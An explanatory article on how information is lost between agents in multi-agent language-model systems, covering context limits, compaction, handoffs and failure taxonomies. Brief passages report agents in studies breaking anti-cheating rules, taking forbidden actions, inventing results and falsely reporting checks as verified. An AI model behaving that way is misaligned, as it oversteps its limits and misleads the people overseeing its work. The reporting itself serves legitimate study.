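# Information loss and partial views in multi-agent language-model systems

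## What does each agent in a multi-agent system see?

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that work on one task and exchange messages or files. A software company might use one to plan a change to its code, write it, test it and report back. A research tool might send several agents to search different parts of the literature and then merge their findings. Each agent works from only part of the instructions, the evidence and the work so far. Builders mostly intend this, but it can make the system less reliable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, starts from the premise that a group of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily a safe and reliable system. One reason is that the agent making a decision may lack a fact that the whole task depends on, even though another agent has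 it.

### One agent and its context

An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, a record of what it has seen, and tools such as a web search or a command line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. The complete log of messages, calls and results is called the *trace*.

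The *context* is all the text the model receives at one of these steps. Codex resends the conversation with every request because the requests are stateless, meaning that none relies on the server having stored the previous one. The agent can use a file it opened forty steps ago only if the file's text, or some summary of it, is still in the prompt.

A model also has what it learned in training, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters. This includes the grammar of Python and the usual layout of an invoice, but not a rule that a client wrote last Tuesday. Facts about the particular task can affect an agent's decisions only once they are in its context. Heng writes in *Global Coherence* (2026) that a stronger model makes better local decisions but "cannot see what is missing from its context".

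Agents can add to their context by retrieving information. A coding agent, for example, can search a folder or open a document. But it needs a tool that can reach the document and a reason to look, and an agent that doesn't know a rule exists often has no reason to look for it.

Contexts also have a maximum length, which Anthropic's *Context windows* gives as 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) for some Claude models and a million for newer ones. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, in a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later. An agent has a *partial view* when its context holds only part of what the whole task depends on. A single agent can end up with a partial view through compaction, and every agent in a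 multi-agent system starts with one.

### Why builders divide the work

Designers limit what each agent sees mainly because a model's accuracy and recall decline as its context grows, a problem engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history would add more than 2,000 tokens to its context, nearly all irrelevant to the fault. A separate lookup agent can read the history and pass back only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The support agent benefits from not seeing the rest, provided the lookup agent chose well.

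Builders also use multiple agents so that they can search different places at once. Anthropic describes the gain as thoroughness more than speed, since the extra computation often makes the whole job take longer. Splitting the work also lets builders give each specialist a smaller set of tools, which helps because an agent with twenty or more often struggles to pick the right one.

Finally, builders may deliberately narrow an agent's view when its job is to check another agent's work. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which the tool settings enforce limits on what an evaluating agent can read, because an evaluator that knows supporting evidence exists might pass a draft that fails to present it.

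Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It has also seen teams work for months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that a single agent with a better prompt did as well. These findings run somewhat against Anthropic's commercial interest, since it sells tokens.

### The common arrangements

In a *pipeline*, agents work one after another, for instance on design, coding and then testing. In each *handoff*, one agent passes its work to the next, along with any accompanying text or files. The tester knows only what the design and coding agents passed on about the client's wishes. For this reason, Anthropic advises against splitting one piece of work by phase, and compares the result to the game of telephone. In an experiment it ran with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents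 used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Some pipelines use a router that sends each event to the agents subscribed to that type. If the router drops an event, the system keeps running and reports no error.

A more common design has a *lead agent*, also called an orchestrator, that divides the task, instructs *subagents* and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this as the starting point for most uses. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent receives its standing instructions, the prompt the lead wrote for it, descriptions of its tools and, by default, the project's instruction file. It does not receive the lead's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The lead receives only the subagent's final message. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens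 and return one or two thousand.

Some subagents see more than usual, and others see less. A "fork" is a subagent that starts with a copy of the lead's whole conversation. In contrast, two of the built-in subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, skip the project's instruction file to stay fast and cheap, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. So a rule that a team writes into that file will reach some of its subagents but not others.

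The lead is also the only channel between subagents. If one subagent finds a security flaw that affects another's work, the lead has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on.

*Peer discussion* removes that bottleneck, at least in principle. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams whose members share a task list and message one another directly. The members still start without the lead's conversation history, and messaging only helps when an agent realises that a colleague needs to know something. Anthropic warns in its account of agent teams that when one member's work affects another's, neither may be aware of it.

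The simplest arrangement pairs a producer with a *reviewer agent*, which either accepts the work or returns it with comments for another attempt. The reviewer usually gets the finished product and a list of criteria, but not the history of how the product was made. Anthropic found that a reviewer told only to check that the work is good tends to approve it with little scrutiny. Real systems mix these arrangements, and many add a *shared store*, such as a folder or database that several agents can read and write.

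### A small example

Suppose a chain of shops wants a program that exports its customer list for a mailing firm. Someone at the chain pastes a forty-page *specification* into a conversation with a lead agent. The specification states everything the program must and must not do, including a rule on page 31 that exports must leave out customers of the Leeds branch, because the chain has sold that branch.

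The lead writes half a page of instructions for a coder. They list the columns, the file format, the location of the database, and a request for tests, but not the Leeds rule. The coder writes the program, its tests pass, and it reports that the export works. The lead then sends a reviewer the same brief and the location of the code. The reviewer checks the code against each line of the brief, finds that it does everything listed, and approves it. The lead tells the chain that the job is done, and the mailing firm writes to several thousand people who are now another company's customers.

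| | Lead agent | Coder | Reviewer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Full specification, with the Leeds rule | Yes | No | No |
| The half-page brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The coder's tool results and abandoned attempts | No | Yes | No |
| The finished code | No, only the coder's report | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer's verdict | Yes | No | Yes |

The lead has the rule but has not read the code, and the coder and reviewer, who have the code, have never seen the rule. Anyone who had both would probably spot the problem quickly, but no agent does. The code matches the brief, so the reviewer was not careless to approve it, and a second reviewer with the same brief would have no better grounds for objecting. The lead could have caught the mistake by comparing the code with page 31, but the report of success and the approval gave it little reason to.

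### Four ways a needed fact can fail to count

In the example, the agent that held the fact never passed it on, and this also happens in recorded runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts such failures into types, includes a trace in which a phone agent did not tell its supervisor what format a username had to take. The supervisor did not ask. It tried repeatedly to log in without success, and the task failed.

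A fact can also arrive altered. Suppose the lead does mention the rule, but shortens it to "leave out Leeds customers". The coder then filters by home address, which wrongly removes people who live in Leeds but shop in Bradford and keeps people who live in Bradford but used the Leeds branch. Heng gives a numerical example, in which agents record the length of one beam in different units. If one conversion divides by 25 instead of 25.4, a beam of 1 metre comes back as 1.016 metres, which is plausible enough that nobody checks it.

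An agent can also receive a fact intact and not use it. The lead might forward all forty pages, including the Leeds rule, and the coder might still write the program without applying the rule. Context rot makes this more likely, but length is not the only cause. Heng ran a task in which a team of agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Without a running count, the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. With the live count in their contexts, the agents still exceeded it in four out of five. The overruns stopped only when the harness kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but it shows that an agent won't always act on a number in its context.

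The last possibility is that no agent ever had the fact. Perhaps the chain sold the Leeds branch after it wrote the specification, and the sale is mentioned only in an email between two directors. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) warns about sources like this, including private messages and hallway conversations.

Heng proves when agents can act correctly despite such a gap. Let *x* be a possible state of the world, Ω(*x*) everything the agents observe in that state, and *C*(*x*) the set of actions that would be valid in it. A rule for choosing actions can be right in every state if and only if, for each observation *y*, at least one action belongs to *C*(*x*) for every *x* with Ω(*x*) = *y*. In our example, the forty pages are the same whether the chain has sold the branch or still owns it and wants those customers on the list, but no single program is correct in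 both states. With *k* states that look the same to the agents, and no action valid in more than one of them, the best guessing strategy succeeds with probability 1/*k*.

Discussion among the agents does not supply the missing information, because their messages contain only what follows from their existing observations. Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which the correct answer depended on the last event in a history of changes. A model that could see the event solved all 40. When the event was hidden and three histories were equally consistent with the log, the model solved between 12 and 17, whether it reasoned for longer, voted or split into roles. Chance would give about 13. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40. Heng built the tasks so that the hidden event was unrecoverable, so the result illustrates the theorem but does not show how often real projects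 contain such gaps. Real agents can often ask the client a question, and the theorem does not apply then because the answer is a new observation.

The four cases need different fixes. If any agent had the rule, a fuller or clearer brief or a check in the harness could have prevented the error in the export. Otherwise, someone has to ask the chain what the rule is.

### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She used the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it. Division of labour is enough to cause this. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, engineers raised concerns before the launch, but the relevant information never came together in one place.

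The resemblance to the export program is plain, and several writers have taken it further. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that the failures Cemri and colleagues catalogued from 1,642 traces sort "almost perfectly" into the problems that organization science considers universal. That is suggestive, though broad categories can fit a great many failures. Jeremy McEntire, an engineer whose report Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News covered in *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making*, claims more boldly that AI systems fail for the same structural reasons as human organizations, even though every specifically human cause is absent. If McEntire is right, an organization's structure can cause information to go missing even without office politics or fear of the boss.

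*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) objects to copying human hierarchies at all. Human developers remember past decisions and know a good deal that nobody wrote down, and they use that knowledge to push back when instructions are ambiguous or contradictory. Agents with job titles such as "AI Product Manager" and "AI Developer" have the hierarchy without that knowledge. A programmer employed by the chain of shops would probably have heard about the sale of the Leeds branch, and might have asked about it even if the brief didn't mention it. The coder agent had only the half page and whatever it could find in the database.

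## What failures have researchers catalogued?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about how multi-agent systems fail by reading traces, the records of individual runs. They sort the failures they find into named types and count each type. Later studies mostly build on one such taxonomy, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2025. The INSEAD comparison with human organizations also uses it. Readers may turn to MAST to learn how often agents lose, withhold or ignore information, but its percentages are easy to misread.

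### Building MAST

Six experts read about 150 traces without a fixed list of failures and drew their categories from what they found, a method called grounded theory. Three annotators then independently labelled a set of traces, compared their labels and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed. A language model then used the final definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The frameworks include ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play the staff of a software company, and Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code.

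The annotators measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two readers each mark 10 traces out of 100 as "information withheld". Random marking would make them agree on 82 of the 100, nearly always because neither marked the trace. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is a better reflection of their agreement than 90%, since they both marked only 5 of the 15 traces that either of them marked.

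The MAST annotators reached a high kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces, which is too few to test the rare labels. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) assigned an average of 2.9 MAST labels per run to 95 failed runs. At that rate, 15 traces would have about 44 labels, and withheld information, which accounts for less than 1% of labels, would more likely than not be missing. The language model that did most of the labelling agreed with the experts less closely, with a kappa of 0.77.

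### The fourteen failure modes

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages below come from the third version of the paper. The last column marks the modes that directly concern information an agent lost, withheld, ignored or failed to request.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share | Concerns information |
| :- | :- | :- | -: | :- |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | |
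| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% | |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes work that is already complete | 15.7% | |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent exchanges and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% | Yes |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | |
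| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% | Yes |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% | Yes |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% | |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent has a fact that others need and does not share it | 0.85% | Yes |
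| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% | Yes |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% | |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Work ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the goal | 6.2% | |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | The agents skip checks or check only part of the result | 8.2% | |
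| Task verification | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and wrongly accepts it | 9.1% | |

In MAST, "inter-agent misalignment" means only that the agents coordinate badly, whereas "misalignment" in AI safety usually means that an AI has goals its developers did not intend.

The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, so they sum to 100 apart from rounding. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of recorded failures, but one run can contain several kinds of failure, so the share of failed runs with repeated steps could be much higher. Among the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues labelled, 33 had repeated steps, which is more than a third.

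Many secondary sources also give outdated numbers. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, puts the three groups at 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, figures from an earlier version of MAST. The third version has about 44%, 32% and 24%.

The five marked modes add up to 14.55%, nearly half of it from agents that failed to ask. That total depends on which modes are counted, so there is no single correct figure here for how often information loss causes failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) puts only withheld and ignored information in its "Information Loss" group, and those two modes come to 2.75% on MAST's figures. Adding premature termination to the five marked modes would raise their total to about 21%, and that mode is defined partly in terms of information the agents have not yet exchanged.

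### One missing fact, several labels

Cemri and colleagues illustrate withheld information with the phone agent that did not tell its supervisor the username format, but that run fits at least two of MAST's definitions. The phone agent withheld information, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, although each failed login was a reason to ask. An annotator might also label the repeated logins as step repetition. One missing sentence could therefore add two or three entries to the table, only one of them for withholding, which is probably part of why withholding looks so rare. Annotators can also spot a repeated login more easily than a message that no agent sent.

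The Leeds export is even harder to label. A careful annotator who had read page 31 might record both withheld information and incomplete verification. Without that page, the same annotator would find no failure to record, because the coder followed its brief and the reviewer checked every line of the brief.

### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a better design would prevent failures without a better model. They used ChatDev, which originally solved 25.0% of a set of 32 programming tasks. Rewriting the agents' roles so that the senior agent in a conversation had the last word raised this to 34.4%. Another change raised it from 25.0% to 40.6%. The paper's main text describes that change as an added check against the task's overall objectives, but an appendix describes it as a new arrangement of the agents, so it is unclear which part of it helped.

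ChatDev went from solving 8 of the 32 tasks to 11 and then 13. With so few tasks, gains of three and five could be partly luck, and 19 tasks still failed under the better design.

Cemri and colleagues argue from results like these that better models alone will not be enough. The success rate rose while the model stayed the same, so the design must have been responsible for some of the failures. They compare these systems with human organizations, where capable people can still fail together if the structure is bad. If the gains are real, the experiment supports the claim that design matters. However, it doesn't measure how well a stronger model would have done with the original design, so it doesn't show that better models alone can't fix the problem.

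The models in the MAST traces, such as GPT-4o, date from 2023 to early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Some failures, such as repeating finished work, may well have become rarer, but others, such as those caused by an agent's partial view, depend less on the model's ability.

Newer models still fail in recognisable ways. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent frameworks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on 200 difficult web tasks. Of the 600 runs, they kept 536 confirmed failures and sorted them into four categories derived from MAST: broken constraints, repeated steps, unresolved runtime problems, and contradictions between plan, action and outcome. They included only the most common patterns, so rarer failure modes can drop out of the catalogue, and withheld information has no category of its own.

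### Debates that end in the wrong answer

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of communication failures in these debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. The agents got 3,543 wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round of debate.

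Pitre and colleagues' six parent categories are failures of reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. A recovery failure means that the agents had a chance to correct an error, such as a better answer from another agent, and did not take it. They found recovery failures in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence, in 83.4%.

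The 94.9% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a debate that ends in the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error. So Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how they ended. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. This comparison excludes coding tasks, so its figures for failed debates differ from those above.

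| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tool or evidence use | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning errors were equally common whether the group ended up right or wrong. The biggest difference was in a narrower type of error, where agents keep a wrong reading of the question from round to round, which occurred in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Some of the gap may come from the labelling, since the labels for failed debates drew on summaries of how each had failed, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

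Cemri and colleagues also found MAST's failure modes in runs that succeeded. Finding an error in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the error caused the failure.

Pitre and colleagues also tested different designs on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Larger groups made reasoning errors less often but suppressed correct minority answers more often. This is roughly what Heng's theorem would suggest, since more discussion generally doesn't help agents that lack a fact, while looking it up does.

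Across all the debates, an agent that began with a correct minority answer failed to persuade the group in 13.5% of cases and succeeded in 5.8%. A correct answer that only one agent holds is a little like a *private fact* (a relevant fact that only one agent in the system has), except that the other agents in a debate have the same question and could have worked out the answer themselves. The taxonomy is therefore more informative about facts that agents hear but don't use than about facts that never reach them. It does not cover software teams, shared stores or long projects in which agents work mainly through files.

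### Failures that developers report

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) gathered 1,196 failures in 229 software projects from public discussions and code changes on GitHub, rather than from benchmark runs, and compared them with 397 from the research literature. Their taxonomy has 65 types and covers failures in single-agent systems as well. About 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST.

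The mix of failures differs between GitHub and the literature. Failures of an external tool or service made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but 2.8% of those in the literature. Planning failures were more common in the literature, at 8.1% of cases compared with 0.7% on GitHub. So was a broader class that Li and colleagues call learning, which includes lost context, at 19.9% compared with 4.1%.

Li and colleagues caution that the gap in how often failures are reported may reflect what people can observe and choose to report, rather than how often each one happens. A service that goes down usually produces an error message, whereas an agent that never received a rule returns a result that looks finished, so developers may be less likely to notice lost context and report it.

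In a survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), several developers who run multi-agent systems said that its taxonomy should treat misread messages and coordination breakdowns more explicitly. One said that coordination between agents caused bigger problems than individual tool failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes a separate failure type, "Insufficient Context", for bad decisions caused by essential information missing from the model's input. This type is closer to a partial view than any single mode in MAST because it describes what the agent lacked, whereas MAST's "information withholding" describes what another agent did.

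*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 failures, grouped into five classes, in one agent system in daily operation. Most catalogues would miss them because no task visibly failed and every monitor showed normal operation. People discovered the problems hours to months later. Cases from a single system can't show how common silent failures are, but they do show that a count of failed tasks leaves them out.

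Researchers have also started to apply MAST in business settings. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) use it on agents that handle IT incidents and query system logs.

### The same symptom can have different causes

A label in these taxonomies usually describes the visible failure rather than its cause. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, in which case the agent needs fixing. Or the request may have been valid but the service unavailable, in which case changing the agent's instructions would not help.

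Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters. For each of their 95 failed runs, they had a model read the full trace and record where the error entered, then compared that with the MAST labels. Every common label covered several kinds of origin. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs:

| What had gone wrong before the check | Runs |
| :- | -: |
| An agent made a bad decision with adequate information | 16 |
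| An agent made up a fact or result | 16 |
| A handoff corrupted the task | 6 |
| An agent misread or dropped something it had observed | 4 |
| The original brief was defective | 2 |

Builders would need a different remedy for each row. If an agent made up a fact, the verifier should have asked for its source. After a corrupted handoff, a verifier can confirm every detail of an answer and still miss that it answers the wrong question. In some runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents never saw what the user had asked. The six corrupted handoffs are information failures, but the label puts them under verification, so adding up the "information" modes in MAST would miss them.

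The traces also showed that agents often didn't use information they had. In 68 of the 95 runs, some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's context and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. In one case a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

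These origins are also a model's judgements, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often people would agree with them. Using a simple text search, which requires no such judgement, they also found that 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in a public collection had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. MAST has no label for this because its modes describe agents' behaviour.

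Symptoms can still help with repairs, even when the underlying cause is unknown. Luan and colleagues replayed failed runs up to the first suspicious step, gave the agents an instruction based on the symptom there, and let them continue. One such attempt repaired only 20.15% of the failures, but up to three complete reruns without guidance repaired 6.90%.

### How far can one trust the counts?

Annotators often disagree about how to label failures. Li and colleagues started with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.65 for the type of GitHub failure only after refining their rules. For Luan and colleagues, three annotators reached 0.62 for the main category on a version of kappa for more than two people, and a fourth then changed the category set in 21% of cases. Agreement on where a run failed can be lower. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators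 agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them had marked.

The wording of a judge's instructions can change the result more than the choice of judge. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied single models on mathematics problems and defined a failure in which a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. A model judging the transcripts agreed closely with native speakers on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all on whether this failure had occurred (0.09). Two groups of human raters agreed with each other far better (0.66). When the model received the same instructions as the humans, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

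Half of the failures in that study showed evidence of more than one type. The software assigned each failure to the first type that matched, so changing the order of the tests moved one type's share from 26% to 76%. MAST and the debate taxonomy avoid this problem because they allow several labels per run, but it affects any study that reports a single main cause.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of MAST's inter-agent failure modes, such as ignoring another agent, can occur only if agents exchange messages. This further complicates comparisons between designs. A team that communicates more may show more of these failures simply because it has more opportunities for them, and it may still do better overall.

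Chance also affects which failures are recorded. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks from the start, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. A catalogue built from one run per task therefore includes some failures that might not recur and misses some that another run might reveal.

Finally, researchers can label only the traces they can get. Cemri and colleagues left out closed systems, and GitHub reports cover only projects that discuss their problems in public. Companies that run agents on private customer data rarely publish traces, so these catalogues cover such systems poorly. Even a complete trace contains only what reached the system. If the sale of the Leeds branch appeared only in an email between two directors, an annotator could read every message the agents exchanged and still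 record the export as a success.

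## How is information lost when one agent hands work to another?

Traces seldom reveal a fact that no agent passed on, so researchers have built experiments in which they know in advance which facts should be passed on. They can then check where in the handoff any missing facts were lost.

The sender selects what the receiver needs, condenses it and puts it into words. The receiver interprets those words and acts on them, and the harness may later compact the receiver's context. The Leeds rule could be lost at any of these points. The lead might leave it out of the brief, condense it to "check for branch exceptions", or phrase it as something the client would prefer. The coder might misread it, or apply it correctly at first and then lose it when the harness summarizes the conversation.

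### Choosing what to pass on

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide what each subagent needs to know. It used 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, such as the project's background or a reviewer's scoring rules. In the correct answers, each role gets exactly the pieces it needs for its job. Every scenario also includes a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model that writes the subagents' briefs but is no use to the subagents. The models did each scenario twice, once listing the pieces for each role and once writing the briefs.

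A model passes a scenario only if every role gets all the pieces it needs and no others. The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. An unnecessary piece counts as a failure just as an omission does, so these figures don't show how often a subagent would have lacked something. The separate counts, here from the listing task, are more useful for that:

| Model | Needed pieces that the model included | Included pieces that the role needed | Scenarios passed |
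| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 97.1% | 20.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar pass rates, but Gemini left out more than a third of the information the roles needed, and Claude left out less than a twentieth. Across all 33 models, the average answer in this task contained about 2.2 leaks, which are pieces of information given to a role that didn't need them.

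Models were especially likely to omit background that several roles shared. They left it out for 17% to 45% of the reviewers who needed it, depending on how the agents were arranged. More reasoning did not reliably help. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% at medium reasoning effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort.

Leaks can also do harm, as when a coder receives the private tests meant for a reviewer and writes code that passes them without solving the problem. But Sun and colleagues never ran the subagents, so they can't tell how many of the errors would have mattered. They also decided among themselves what information each role needed, and outsiders might have decided differently in some cases.

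### Condensing and phrasing it

Summaries tend to keep the general pattern and drop exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). A summary might drop the Leeds rule because it is an exception to an otherwise simple instruction to export the customer list.

The writer also has to guess what will matter later. *KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, can produce the same summary, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂). An agent with only the summary can't tell which history occurred. Heng's theorem describes the same situation, except that here the system had the missing information and the summary removed it.

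A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is mandatory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied invented office tasks in which something had to happen before an agent could act. A reviewer agent correctly identified what was blocking the action in all 1,296 runs. A model then wrote a handoff under varying conditions, and another agent chose what to do. In one example, an agent could not send a document outside the company without a security approval, which was missing. The handoff mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the receiving agent tried to send the document.

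When the handoff copied the reviewer's finding directly, every obstacle survived and no agent took a forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of the obstacles were weakened or lost. When the handoff left the approval for someone else to resolve later, 76.7% were weakened or lost, and the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs.

The researchers chose conditions likely to weaken the requirement, and they told the receiving agent to obey explicit obstacles and treat caveats as optional, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. Under those instructions, adding a label that marked the obstacle as a reason to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. For the export program, "leave out Leeds customers" would probably be safer than "the chain has sold its Leeds branch",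 which leaves the coder to work out that those customers should be excluded.

### What reaches the receiver's work

An agent that receives a summary hasn't seen the sender's evidence, so it often can't tell the sender's guesses from established facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 35 failed runs of agents that had continued from summaries. In 29, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary.

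Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, measured how much of a specification gets from one agent into another's work. Each team has three agents in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own file permissions:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reads the full specification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edits and runs the code | No | Yes | No |
| Gives the final verdict | No | No | Yes |

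The executor works from a short brief and whatever the planner sends it. In 161 of the benchmark's 851 task templates, the researchers wrote critical constraints that appear only in the full specification, so the executor depends on the planner to pass them on. The verifier could in principle catch a missing constraint, but in practice verifiers often approved failing work. The operating system enforces the separation between roles because an agent that is merely told to plan may also write the code, and the team's success would then be weak evidence that its agents communicated well.

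Kim and colleagues searched 792 runs on 15 tasks for the specification's critical tokens, the fragments of text that carry its important details. On average, 79% of these tokens appeared in the planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the executor's tool inputs and outputs (the commands it ran, the files it wrote and the results it got back).

The 24% may understate how much reached the executor, because an agent can use a constraint without repeating its wording. If the planner writes "reject negative quantities", the executor might write code that tests whether a number is below zero, and the search would find no match. The search also misses anything the executor read and considered but didn't put into a tool call. On the other hand, the figure could be too high if a token it counted was already in a file that the executor opened.

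A lost detail does not always cause a failure. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model on TeamBench's main set of 90 tasks, passed 35.6% of them with the full specification and 33.3% without it. Many of TeamBench's tasks come from GitHub bug reports, so a model may be able to tell from the code itself what needs fixing.

### Losing it later

A receiver can understand a constraint and follow it at first, then lose it when its context is compacted into a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this with single agents on long programming tasks that had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though each summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

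Each new summary was written from the previous one, so a rule that had been dropped did not come back. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) makes the same point generally: compacting an already compacted text can only discard more. Some of the rise may come from the mix of models, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures and the models differed greatly in how much they dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

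The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the losses did not explain why they cheated. More frequent compaction barely changed task scores for two of the models, whose progress was saved in files they could reread.

Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the half-finished code, but an instruction not to touch something usually leaves no trace in the files.

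### What later agents can and can't recover

Information theory sets a limit on how far later agents can repair a bad handoff. Suppose that X determines Y and Y determines Z, possibly with some randomness at each step, so that X affects Z only through Y. The *data-processing inequality* states that Z then carries no more information about X than Y does:

If X → Y → Z, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

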